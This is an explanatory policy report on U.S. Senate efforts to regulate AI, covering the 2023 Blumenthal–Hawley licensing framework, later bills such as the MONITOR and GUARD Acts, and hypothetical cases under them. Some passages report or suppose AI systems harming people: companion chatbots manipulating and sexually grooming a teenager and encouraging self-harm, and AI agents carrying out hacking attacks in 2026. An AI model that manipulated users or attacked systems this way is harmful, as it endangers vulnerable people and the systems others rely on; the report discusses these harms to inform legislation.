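William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was more doubtful. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing but pointed out that existing laws already covered many uses. He called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction" and said people would always decide how much power to give a model. He argued that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, because developers abroad could use other companies' chips and freely available software. If he was right, an American license would restrain only part of the industry.

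When Blumenthal asked about loss of control, Dally answered that a person should stand between a model's output and anything dangerous. That works only where companies choose to keep a person there. His answer is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, because more AI agents act without approval at each step.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against what he called half measures, including transparency, efforts to reduce bias, ethical principles, audits and certifications. He considered audits and certifications necessary but easy for companies to turn into box-checking. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whose data they use. He also wanted to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public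 places.

Hartzog's criticism applies to the parts of the framework that relied on disclosure, testing and audits. But the framework would also have let injured people sue, and a license that a regulator can refuse is stronger than a checklist. The framework did not address his more difficult question of whether some systems should exist at all.

Hawley returned to the subjects of children and China, asking whether a Microsoft engineer in China could see what an American child had typed into Bing Chat, the company's chatbot. Smith said he did not believe so and promised to check. Hawley then asked him to raise the chatbot's minimum age from 13 and to verify users' ages. Smith would not commit to either and said an AI tutor could help a 14-year-old studying algebra.

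Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy, a Republican member of the subcommittee, thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a comprehensive bill and expected small steps. He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had a bill intended only to let consumers know when AI had produced something and who owned the system.

### From testimony to text

Several of the framework's provisions resemble witnesses' proposals, although the senators also met Altman, Amodei and Smith privately and could draw on their own staff and earlier bills.

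- The license and the independent oversight body follow Altman's and Marcus's proposals in May, which Bengio and Russell supported in July.
- Testing before release and outside audits came up at both hearings. Amodei made the most detailed case for them.
- The duty to report serious incidents was Blumenthal's suggestion in July.
- The right to know when one is dealing with an AI system had support from Altman, Montgomery and Russell.
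- Export controls on advanced chips and models match Amodei's request to secure the supply chain and Hawley's questions about China.
- "Safety brakes" for AI in high-risk settings was Microsoft's term. Blumenthal used it in July when he asked about Russell's shutdown proposal.
- The right to sue was Hawley's idea from the first hearing.

The senators left out several measures and concerns that witnesses had raised. The framework does not propose an international agency, although Marcus and Altman had both asked for global coordination. It includes no money for safety research, which all three July witnesses wanted and Blumenthal had supported. It does not address the open release of powerful models, even though Bengio and Amodei had warned that a company cannot monitor or withdraw a model once anyone can download it. It also omits the forced recalls that Russell had proposed.

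The framework also left out the limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare that Blumenthal had listed in July. Hawley and Klobuchar dealt with elections separately, in a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates that they introduced on the day of the September hearing. Both senators had named jobs as a leading fear, but the framework would only have the new body study AI's effects on them. Blumenthal acknowledged in September that it did not deal with unemployment directly. The framework did not include the six-month pause in training more powerful models that Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter. In May, Blumenthal had rejected a pause because foreign competitors would not stop.

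### Did the companies write it?

Critics could point to Blumenthal's statement, when announcing the September hearing, that top executives and leading experts "will help us shape legislation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023). No representative of workers or of small AI developers testified at any of the three hearings. Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" in the written testimony reproduced in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

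The proposal included much of what the companies had asked for. It had the licensing agency and independent audits that OpenAI wanted, the testing and supply chain controls that Anthropic wanted, and the licenses and safety brakes that Microsoft wanted. These companies would have obtained a license more easily than smaller competitors, which is the usual reason given for saying that regulation protects the firms it covers.

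The companies did not have a common agenda. IBM opposed a new agency, but the framework proposed one, although it also covered high-risk uses, as IBM wanted, and not only advanced models. Export controls of the kind Anthropic favored would reduce Nvidia's sales. Altman wanted to license future systems, but the framework went further and gave GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, as its example of a model that would need a license.

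The academic witnesses' testimony is better evidence against the charge. Marcus, Bengio and Russell all supported licensing, and Marcus also accused the companies of asking the public to simply trust them. Licensing would probably have been on the senators' list even without Altman's testimony, though his support made it easier to present as reasonable.

Company witnesses rarely objected outright. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules. Apart from IBM's objection to an agency, witnesses resisted most clearly when a senator asked for something specific. When Hawley proposed a new right to sue, Altman asked whether people could not already sue, and supported only "clearer laws". Smith declined Hawley's request to raise the age limit for Bing Chat, and the framework called for strict limits on AI products for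 children. Neither of Hawley's proposals came from the companies.

So the companies had the most influence over the provisions on licensing and testing, and the least over those on liability and children. Blumenthal knew that their general support for rules might not last. He remarked in May that industries often tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules".

### The 2024 hearings

The subcommittee held three more AI hearings in 2024. The January hearing covered journalism, and the April hearing covered election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). In September the senators heard from people who had worked at or helped govern AI companies, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. This time no current executive of a leading AI developer testified about what regulation the industry could accept.

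None of the six hearings advanced the framework, and the two senators never turned it into a bill. The election bill that Hawley wrote with Klobuchar got further because she chaired the Senate Rules Committee. The committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it.

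## The 2023 framework: how licensing would have worked

The 2023 framework is a single page of about 500 words. Its five parts cover licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. It was released on September 8, 2023, though some sources give September 7. The senators described the framework in interviews on September 7, and *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (Kang, 2023) reported that they planned to announce it. Blumenthal announced it on Twitter the next day, according to DataGuidance's *Senators introduce bipartisan AI framework*. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), gives the earlier date, probably because the interviews took place that day.

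### From registration to a license

A company would have to register if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models "used in high-risk situations". The senators gave GPT-4 as the example of the first and facial recognition as the example of the second. A model could therefore fall under the rules because of its abilities or its use, whatever its size.

Registration alone is a weak requirement. A company files information about its models, and the government learns who is building what. The framework goes further by making the license conditional on four programs that a developer must maintain:

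- risk management, which means identifying how a model could cause harm and acting to prevent it
- testing before release
- data governance, which means controlling what data the company collects, how it gets the data and who may use it
- incident reporting, which means telling the oversight body when something goes wrong

The senators defined none of these terms, so the descriptions above follow ordinary usage.

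All four conditions concern a company's practices rather than its models' performance. A developer would need a testing program, but the framework does not require a model to pass any test. In drug approval, by contrast, the regulator judges each product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for "approval regulation" of frontier AI, cites the framework among earlier calls for that approach, although the framework contains no step at which the oversight body approves a particular model.

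The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", according to the text from Richard Blumenthal's Senate office. That wording leaves it unclear whether the body could also inspect companies that already held licenses. The senators presumably meant that it could, since incident reports would otherwise be of little use, but a statute would have to provide for it.

The senators only suggested "considering" shared enforcement with state attorneys general. Under that arrangement, a state could bring a case under the federal rules without waiting for the federal body to act. This would help if that body were slow or too friendly to the industry, but it could also leave a company facing 50 state officials who each read a vague condition differently. The framework does not settle whether states could add their own AI rules.

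According to the last sentence on licensing, the oversight body's staff "must be subject to strong conflict of interest rules". The senators wanted to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the "revolving door", in which people move back and forth between an agency and the companies it regulates. Such rules typically bar officials from owning shares in those companies and from working for them for some time after leaving. They would also make it harder to hire qualified staff, because many of the people best able to evaluate a frontier model work for AI companies or own stock in them.

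### What the senators left open

A statute would have had to settle at least eight questions that the framework does not:

- Which general-purpose models count as "sophisticated"? GPT-4 is an example and not a measurement. A company with a slightly weaker model could not tell whether it needed a license, or whether the line would move as models improved.
- Does the license cover a company, the training of a model or its release? The wording points to the company. In Senator Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Blumenthal described licenses for "companies engaged in the high-risk AI development".
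- On what grounds could the oversight body refuse or withdraw a license? A company without the four programs would presumably not get one, but the framework sets no standard for how good the programs must be.
- How could a company appeal, and how long could the body take to decide?
- Do the rules differ for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it?
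- Who would pay for the body, and how large would it be?
- Is it a new agency? The transparency part calls it a "new oversight body", which could mean a separate commission or an office inside an existing department.
- What is the penalty for operating without a license?

Such gaps are normal in a statement of principles. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the senators had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to get comments. Still, much work remained. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the Great American AI Act, a 2026 House discussion draft that also dealt with frontier models, ran to 269 pages.

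### The other four parts

The part on legal accountability would let the oversight body and injured people sue AI companies, and would clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI. The two senators pursued both ideas in separate bills. This part also calls on Congress to directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

The national security part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. Controls on chips already existed in 2023, but controls on models were a newer idea. In June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study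 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The government did this without a new law based on the framework.

The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that build on the model. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them in some other technical way. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The disclosure duties apply to "developers" in general, with no mention of licenses or size, so read literally they would cover a student who publishes a small model as well as OpenAI.

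The part on consumers and children applies to companies that use AI in "high-risk or consequential situations", such as a bank deciding on loans. They would have to install "safety brakes". The senators' only examples of these are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review, though the term suggests a way of stopping a system. Consumers would also control how AI systems use their personal data. The framework calls for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but does not describe any.

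### Two companies under the framework

A company that had built a model somewhat better than GPT-4 and planned to release it as a chatbot would clearly need a license. It probably should have registered before training began, because the rule applies to companies "developing" such models, but the framework sets no deadline.

The company's tests might then show that the chatbot gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, the risk Amodei had described in July. The testing program would have worked, but the framework does not settle whether the company may release the model anyway. The oversight body could argue that releasing it would show a failure of risk management, but a judge reviewing the body's decision would find no standard to apply.

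The framework is clearer about what happens after release. If the chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the company must report the incident, which goes into the public database, and victims may be able to sue. When the company builds its next model, it must give the oversight body information about that model too. It is uncertain whether the company must also apply for another license, though the framework's focus on companies suggests that it would keep its existing one.

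A firm with ten employees that sells face-matching software to shops and police departments would also need a license. It would have to maintain the same four programs as OpenAI, because the framework has no lighter version for small firms. It would also have to tell its customers how accurate the software is and where it fails. If the software wrongly matched a shopper to a photograph of a thief, the shop would have to tell the shopper that AI had made the decision and offer a human review.

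Small changes to this example make the result hard to predict. The same software could sort family photographs, which few people would call high-risk. The phrase "high-risk situations" suggests that only some uses count, but the senators' example, facial recognition, is a technology rather than a situation. If the firm had built its product on another company's model, the wording seems to put the duty on that company, which may not know that anyone is using its model to identify shoppers.

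### The case for licensing

Scholars have defended licensing with two different dangers in mind, and these roughly match the framework's two kinds of model.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) addresses severe risks to public safety from the most capable models. It would reserve licensing for activities where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. A license could cover a model's wide release, as in other high-risk industries, or its development. It argues that a release license alone might not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its developer applied to release it.

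This argument gives the framework only partial support. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, whereas the senators named GPT-4, which was already on the market. The disagreement is mostly about timing, and later events have favored the senators' position. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. That is much closer than anything GPT-4 could do to what Anderljung and colleagues thought might justify a license.

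Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, were more concerned with harm to individuals, such as discrimination. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), they argued that regulators act too late when they wait for AI to injure someone, since many victims have little or no chance of compensation. They would require developers to prove before release that a high-risk system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. This reasoning supports a license for the facial-recognition firm even though its software could never cause a catastrophe. Their proposal also requires more than the framework does, because a developer would have to prove something about the product itself.

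The senators covered both pathogen risks and false matches with one license and one set of conditions. That is convenient in a one-page outline, but the two risks require almost entirely different tests, and a regulator would need different experts for each.

Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that general rules on drug and airline safety had not removed the need for specific rules on medical devices and cars. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI needs no rules of its own, but it does not show that those rules should include a license. Jason Matheny, who led the research organization RAND, argued for licensing in Senate testimony quoted in *Certified Safe*. He wanted a licensing regime that would give the government guarantees about a model's security before deployment.

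Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave the framework qualified support. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to license AI software. But CSET argued that the government could not license developers properly until it had defined safety, responsibility and harm. It offered its work on the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, as a starting point. It was also exploring market incentives and liability as ways to make companies put people's well-being ahead of profit.

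CSET's point about definitions is fair. A court deciding whether a company was careless also needs some idea of what careful development looks like, but it can work this out case by case after an injury. A licensing body has to decide before anyone may go ahead.

### Objections and replies

Many people's first worry about licensing is that AI companies would capture the regulator, a concern Hawley himself had raised in May 2023. Conflict-of-interest rules address only part of this problem, because even an official with no shares and no plans to join the industry would depend on AI companies for access to their models and for much of the expertise needed to understand those models.

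It is less clear that large companies want licensing to shut out rivals. Kang reported in 2023 that Google, like IBM, had argued against a new oversight office. Anthropic's behavior in 2026 also fits poorly with that theory. That October it circulated a draft bill that would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to a company spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the same subject, and thought Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

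If Hashim is right, companies can gain more from weak rules than from a license that keeps out competitors, and regulatory capture is a risk under any system in which they help write the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups raised this concern in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), which urged Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Capture is a greater danger under licensing, though, because an agency that can refuse permits, unlike one that only collects reports, can decide who competes.

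Licensing could also keep out small companies even without regulatory capture. Paperwork, testing and lawyers cost large and small companies similar amounts, so they burden small companies more. Blumenthal wanted rules that would encourage "new businesses", but the framework contains no exemption or reduced duty for them.

Later bills offer a partial solution. CSIS found that American frontier bills often limit their coverage by training compute, training cost, or developer revenue. Such a threshold should protect most startups, and a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay to apply for a license. It does not help a small facial-recognition firm, whose product is high-risk because of how it is used. A wrongful arrest is just as serious when the software comes from a firm with ten employees. The government could lower the firm's costs, for example by providing standard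 tests, but the framework does not mention this.

Open-weight models pose a problem that thresholds cannot fully solve. Supporters value these models because researchers can study them and small companies can build on them without depending on a large developer. But as Bengio and Amodei had warned, developers lose control of a model once people download it. A license that required developers to monitor the model's use, report every incident or recall it would therefore amount to a ban on open release.

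California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and modified versions of them. CSIS found that this was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the best reason to examine an open model before release is that it cannot be recalled afterward. That seems right for models with proven dangerous abilities, and a requirement limited to them would leave most open models alone. But an American licensing requirement would not stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable model, so the benefit depends on how far ahead American companies are, or on whether other countries adopt similar rules.

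The most serious objection is that regulators may not be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines four common proposals that the framework also includes: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argues that experts had not agreed on standards for measuring goals such as safety and fairness, and that these goals often conflict. For example, a company needs many photographs labeled by race to check that facial recognition software works equally well for all racial groups, but the framework would also give people control over how AI systems use their personal data.

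The senators avoided the measurement problem by requiring testing programs rather than test results. This would have made licensing easier to administer but removed much of the protection, since a licensed company could still have released a dangerous model.

Private specialists could do the measuring instead. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that promotes this idea, acknowledged in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than the law. He proposed a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But developers may choose the most lenient verifier, so the government would still need enough skill to check the verifiers' work.

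The government has been gaining some of that skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, now has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. These agreements are voluntary and do not solve the problem of standards, but in 2023 the government had almost no such experience. So the objection was stronger against the 2023 framework than it is against a licensing bill today.

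### The MONITOR Act

Licensing lost support after 2023. According to CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law mostly required developers to publish their safety practices. Legislators removed requirements for outside evaluation from the California and New York bills before they became law, though Illinois kept one. In June 2026, the White House set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models.

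Interest in stronger controls returned after incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, by mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on September 23, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The Sanders bill's plan for a new agency is far bolder than Blumenthal and Hawley's.

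Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived licensing. In September, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that one of the most promising suggestions was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and that Congress would have to require them by law. On December 3, he introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service.

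The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called it "a full-on licensing regime" and compared it with two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
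|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Developers, subject to audits by the oversight body | The company needs a license; no approval of individual models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Each advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
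| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act applies its license to a model's release and places its regulator in the Commerce Department, which settles two questions that the framework left open. That placement also makes the regulator less independent than the body Blumenthal and Hawley seem to have had in mind, since the president appoints and can dismiss the commerce secretary. The act concentrates on advanced models, so a small facial-recognition firm would probably not need a license under it.

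Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had backers from both parties in early December. The FRONTIER Act had started with three sponsors from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte, its lead Republican, had not joined the revised version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act without a Republican partner, one month before the Congress was due to end.

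## The liability bills: Section 230, personal data and chatbots

The 2023 framework proposed both licensing and making AI companies liable in court. The two senators did write legislation for the second proposal, jointly introducing bills on Section 230, on personal data and copyrighted works, and on chatbots and children. None of the three would set up a regulator, so each depends on an injured person, a state or the Justice Department bringing a case.

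### Taking away a defense

Section 230 may never have covered a chatbot's answers, because it covers only content that other people provide. The statute treats anyone who helps create a piece of content as a provider of it, so a company whose chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person may have no protection. Courts had not settled the question on June 14, 2023, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). Their example of the harm was deepfakes of ordinary people, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office.

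The bill would have withdrawn Section 230's protection in any case where the underlying conduct involved using or providing generative AI. Tech Policy Press summarizes the bill's definition of generative AI as a system that can generate new text, images, audio or other media from a person's prompts. The official title, given in ProPublica's *S.1993*, refers to "claims and charges", so the bill covered criminal prosecutions as well as lawsuits. Because Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions, the change would mostly have helped private plaintiffs and the states.

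S. 1993 created no new right to sue and set no damages. A person defamed by a chatbot would still have had to prove the case under state defamation law, but the company could no longer have used Section 230 to get it dismissed early.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which took no action on it. On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. He argued that the bill "just says that these huge companies can be liable like any other company", according to his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, which ended the attempt.

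Two days earlier, a coalition of opponents had warned Senate leaders that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2023). The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

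Cruz was an unlikely ally for them. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* traced a popular misreading of Section 230 to him and called most of his reasoning that day misleading, though it granted that he made a few good points. His single objection is poor evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted, but it showed that the Republican who would soon chair the Commerce Committee was willing to publicly block a Hawley AI bill. S. 1993 expired with that Congress in January 2025.

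### Consent for data and copyrighted works

At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in July 2025, Hawley accused AI companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". He and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act on July 21. Unlike the Section 230 bill, it would create a new federal tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue.

The bill would make it a tort to use, sell or otherwise exploit a person's data or copyrighted work without clear, affirmative consent. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, the tort would cover any person or company, and the bill would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission. A company asking for consent would have to name every third party that would get the data. Victims could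 seek money and a court order to stop the practice, and they could join class actions. Class actions may make it worthwhile to sue over data such as browsing history, since one person's claim is rarely worth a lawsuit.

Authors can already sue for copyright infringement, but developers answer that training is "fair use", an exception for certain unlicensed uses. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defense for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in the Anthropic case refused to extend it to the pirated copies the company had kept. A rule requiring consent would presumably remove most of that defense. It would also affect many ordinary businesses outside AI that use personal data without asking clearly.

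Blumenthal said consumers needed legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone". No committee appears to have voted on the bill.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. A companion is roughly a chatbot that behaves like a friend, a lover or a fictional character. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Britt, Murphy and Warner. By December they had seven more cosponsors, from the conservative Tom Cotton of Arkansas to the liberal Peter Welch of Vermont (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). The version the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 carries the names of 20 senators, seven of them Republicans.

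The committee replaced the bill's whole text before approving it. The new version is narrower in most respects but carries higher fines. Both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

| Provision | As introduced | As the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any covered chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, and that shows affection, handles emotional disclosures or keeps up a character |
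| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into such acts |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

A second crime covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or describe it to them erotically. For both crimes, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term. Both crimes and the notice requirement apply to general-purpose chatbots, even where the age checks do not.

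Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and unlock them only for users who proved they were adults. Typing in a birth date would not count as proof. The U.S. attorney general could sue for penalties and restitution over violations of the age-check, notice and companion rules. State attorneys general could sue only for a court order to stop a violation. The bill gives parents no right to sue, which is unusual for a Hawley proposal, but it leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

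The Judiciary Committee approved the new text 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, with bereaved parents in the room. Blumenthal called the issue "a matter of life or death" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). Hawley told Fox News that the bill had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). He demanded an immediate floor vote from Thune, the majority leader, and threatened to force one.

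The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, the last step that Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* lists. No floor vote appears to have followed by early December. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, sponsored the House version.

### Defective products and hacking agents

Hawley wrote two related bills with other Democrats. One, the AI LEAD Act with Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a defective one hurts them. Hawley compared such a lawsuit to a parent suing the maker of a broken toy car, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Many states already hold manufacturers liable for some defects without proof of carelessness, but courts have often hesitated to call software a product, a question the bill would settle for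 AI systems. Its supporters include the trial lawyers' association, whose members would bring the cases, and one AI company, Bria AI. Durbin retires in January 2027, so Hawley will need a new partner to reintroduce it.

The second bill followed the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026. On September 29 Hawley announced a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also confirm that criminal hacking penalties apply to a company or user that deploys an agent to commit crimes. By October 1 Hawley and Murphy had introduced a bill that would make agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

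Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's September 30 hearing that criminal hacking laws could fall short here because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. Ohm wanted Congress to go beyond a recklessness standard and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage no matter how careful it was, Roll Call reported.

### A chatbot that harms a teenager

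Megan Garcia testified to the Senate that chatbots on the app Character.AI had manipulated and sexually groomed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, before he died by suicide, according to K-12 Dive. A simplified version of such a case shows how the bills differ. Suppose a 15-year-old boy spends months talking to a fictional character on a companion app. The character says it loves him, turns the conversation to sex and encourages him when he mentions hurting himself. He is badly injured.

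His parents could sue today under state law, for negligence or for a defective product. Ohm thought old principles of liability could adapt to AI, and Garcia's own lawsuit partly supports that view. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed, treating the app as a product and declining, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it does not bind other courts.

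The parents might never reach a courtroom if the boy had accepted terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration. Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill on November 16, 2026, to stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor is harmed online. The next day, law professor Myriam Gilles told a hearing that laws letting victims sue achieve nothing if companies can move the cases into private arbitration (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

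S. 1993 would have helped the parents only if the company invoked Section 230. That defense is weak when the company's own model generated the words. It is stronger if another user designed the character and wrote its instructions. The company can then argue that part of the content came from someone else, an argument the bill would have barred.

The GUARD Act would apply earlier by requiring the app to keep the boy out. If the company let him in without a proper age check, the attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation and ask the court to order restitution. The company could also face a criminal fine if it were proved to have recklessly ignored what its characters told children. His parents would have to rely on the Justice Department to act or bring a claim under state law.

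If the boy had used a general-purpose chatbot for homework and gradually begun to confide in it, the outcome would be less certain. The committee's definition of a companion includes a chatbot that engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", if it does so in a way that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. A sympathetic reply to a lonely teenager might meet that test, and the company would not know in advance which conversations would make its product a companion under the definition.

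The AI LEAD Act would help the parents most, by letting them sue under federal law wherever they lived. They would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, which is hard when a teenager had other troubles. The personal data bill would matter only if the company had used the boy's messages without consent, and it would compensate him for that use rather than for his injuries. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply because the case involves no hacking.

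### Objections to the bills

Opponents of S. 1993 had a point when they said it did not target "any clear problem". If Section 230 already excludes text that a company's chatbot writes, the bill would mainly have affected mixed cases, such as a website that uses AI to summarize restaurant reviews. A restaurant owner could have sued the site over a summary that accurately repeated a customer's false claim. Hawley replied, in his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*, that people harmed by AI should have their day in court, as they would against any other company. That is a good reason to deny immunity to chatbots, but it does not justify wording that covers every case involving generative AI. A bill limited to content that a company's own system composes would have given Hawley most of what he wanted.

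Free speech is a bigger problem for the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from a whole category of conversation and make adults identify themselves before taking part. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, and Congress could rely on that decision for sexual content. But courts might well be more skeptical of a ban on a companion that talks with a teenager about loneliness or plays a character in a story. The committee probably had such a challenge in mind when it added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

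Age checks also create a privacy risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that every user would have to hand over information such as a government ID, a credit record or biometric data. Because companies would have to repeat the checks periodically, they would need to keep that information or collect it again. The committee met part of this objection by limiting the checks to companion chatbots and accepting age information already verified by a phone's operating system or app store, so the chatbot company need not see an ID. But the committee kept the repeat checks, and someone still has to verify the ID.

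The Record reported that critics also warned the bill's broad language could cut children off from homework help (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). The new definition mostly resolves this concern, except for the uncertainty about emotional disclosures.

Some opponents would rather rely on parents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age checks and bans failed with social media and that Congress should promote parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards. Cruz's bipartisan alternative, the CHATBOT Act, takes a similar approach and centers on family accounts that parents manage, according to *Senate Committee Advances GUARD Act to Restrict AI Chatbots for Minors* (Particle News). The EFF objects to that bill too, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model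 On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Parental controls are less restrictive than a ban, but they do little for a child whose parents have never heard of the app.

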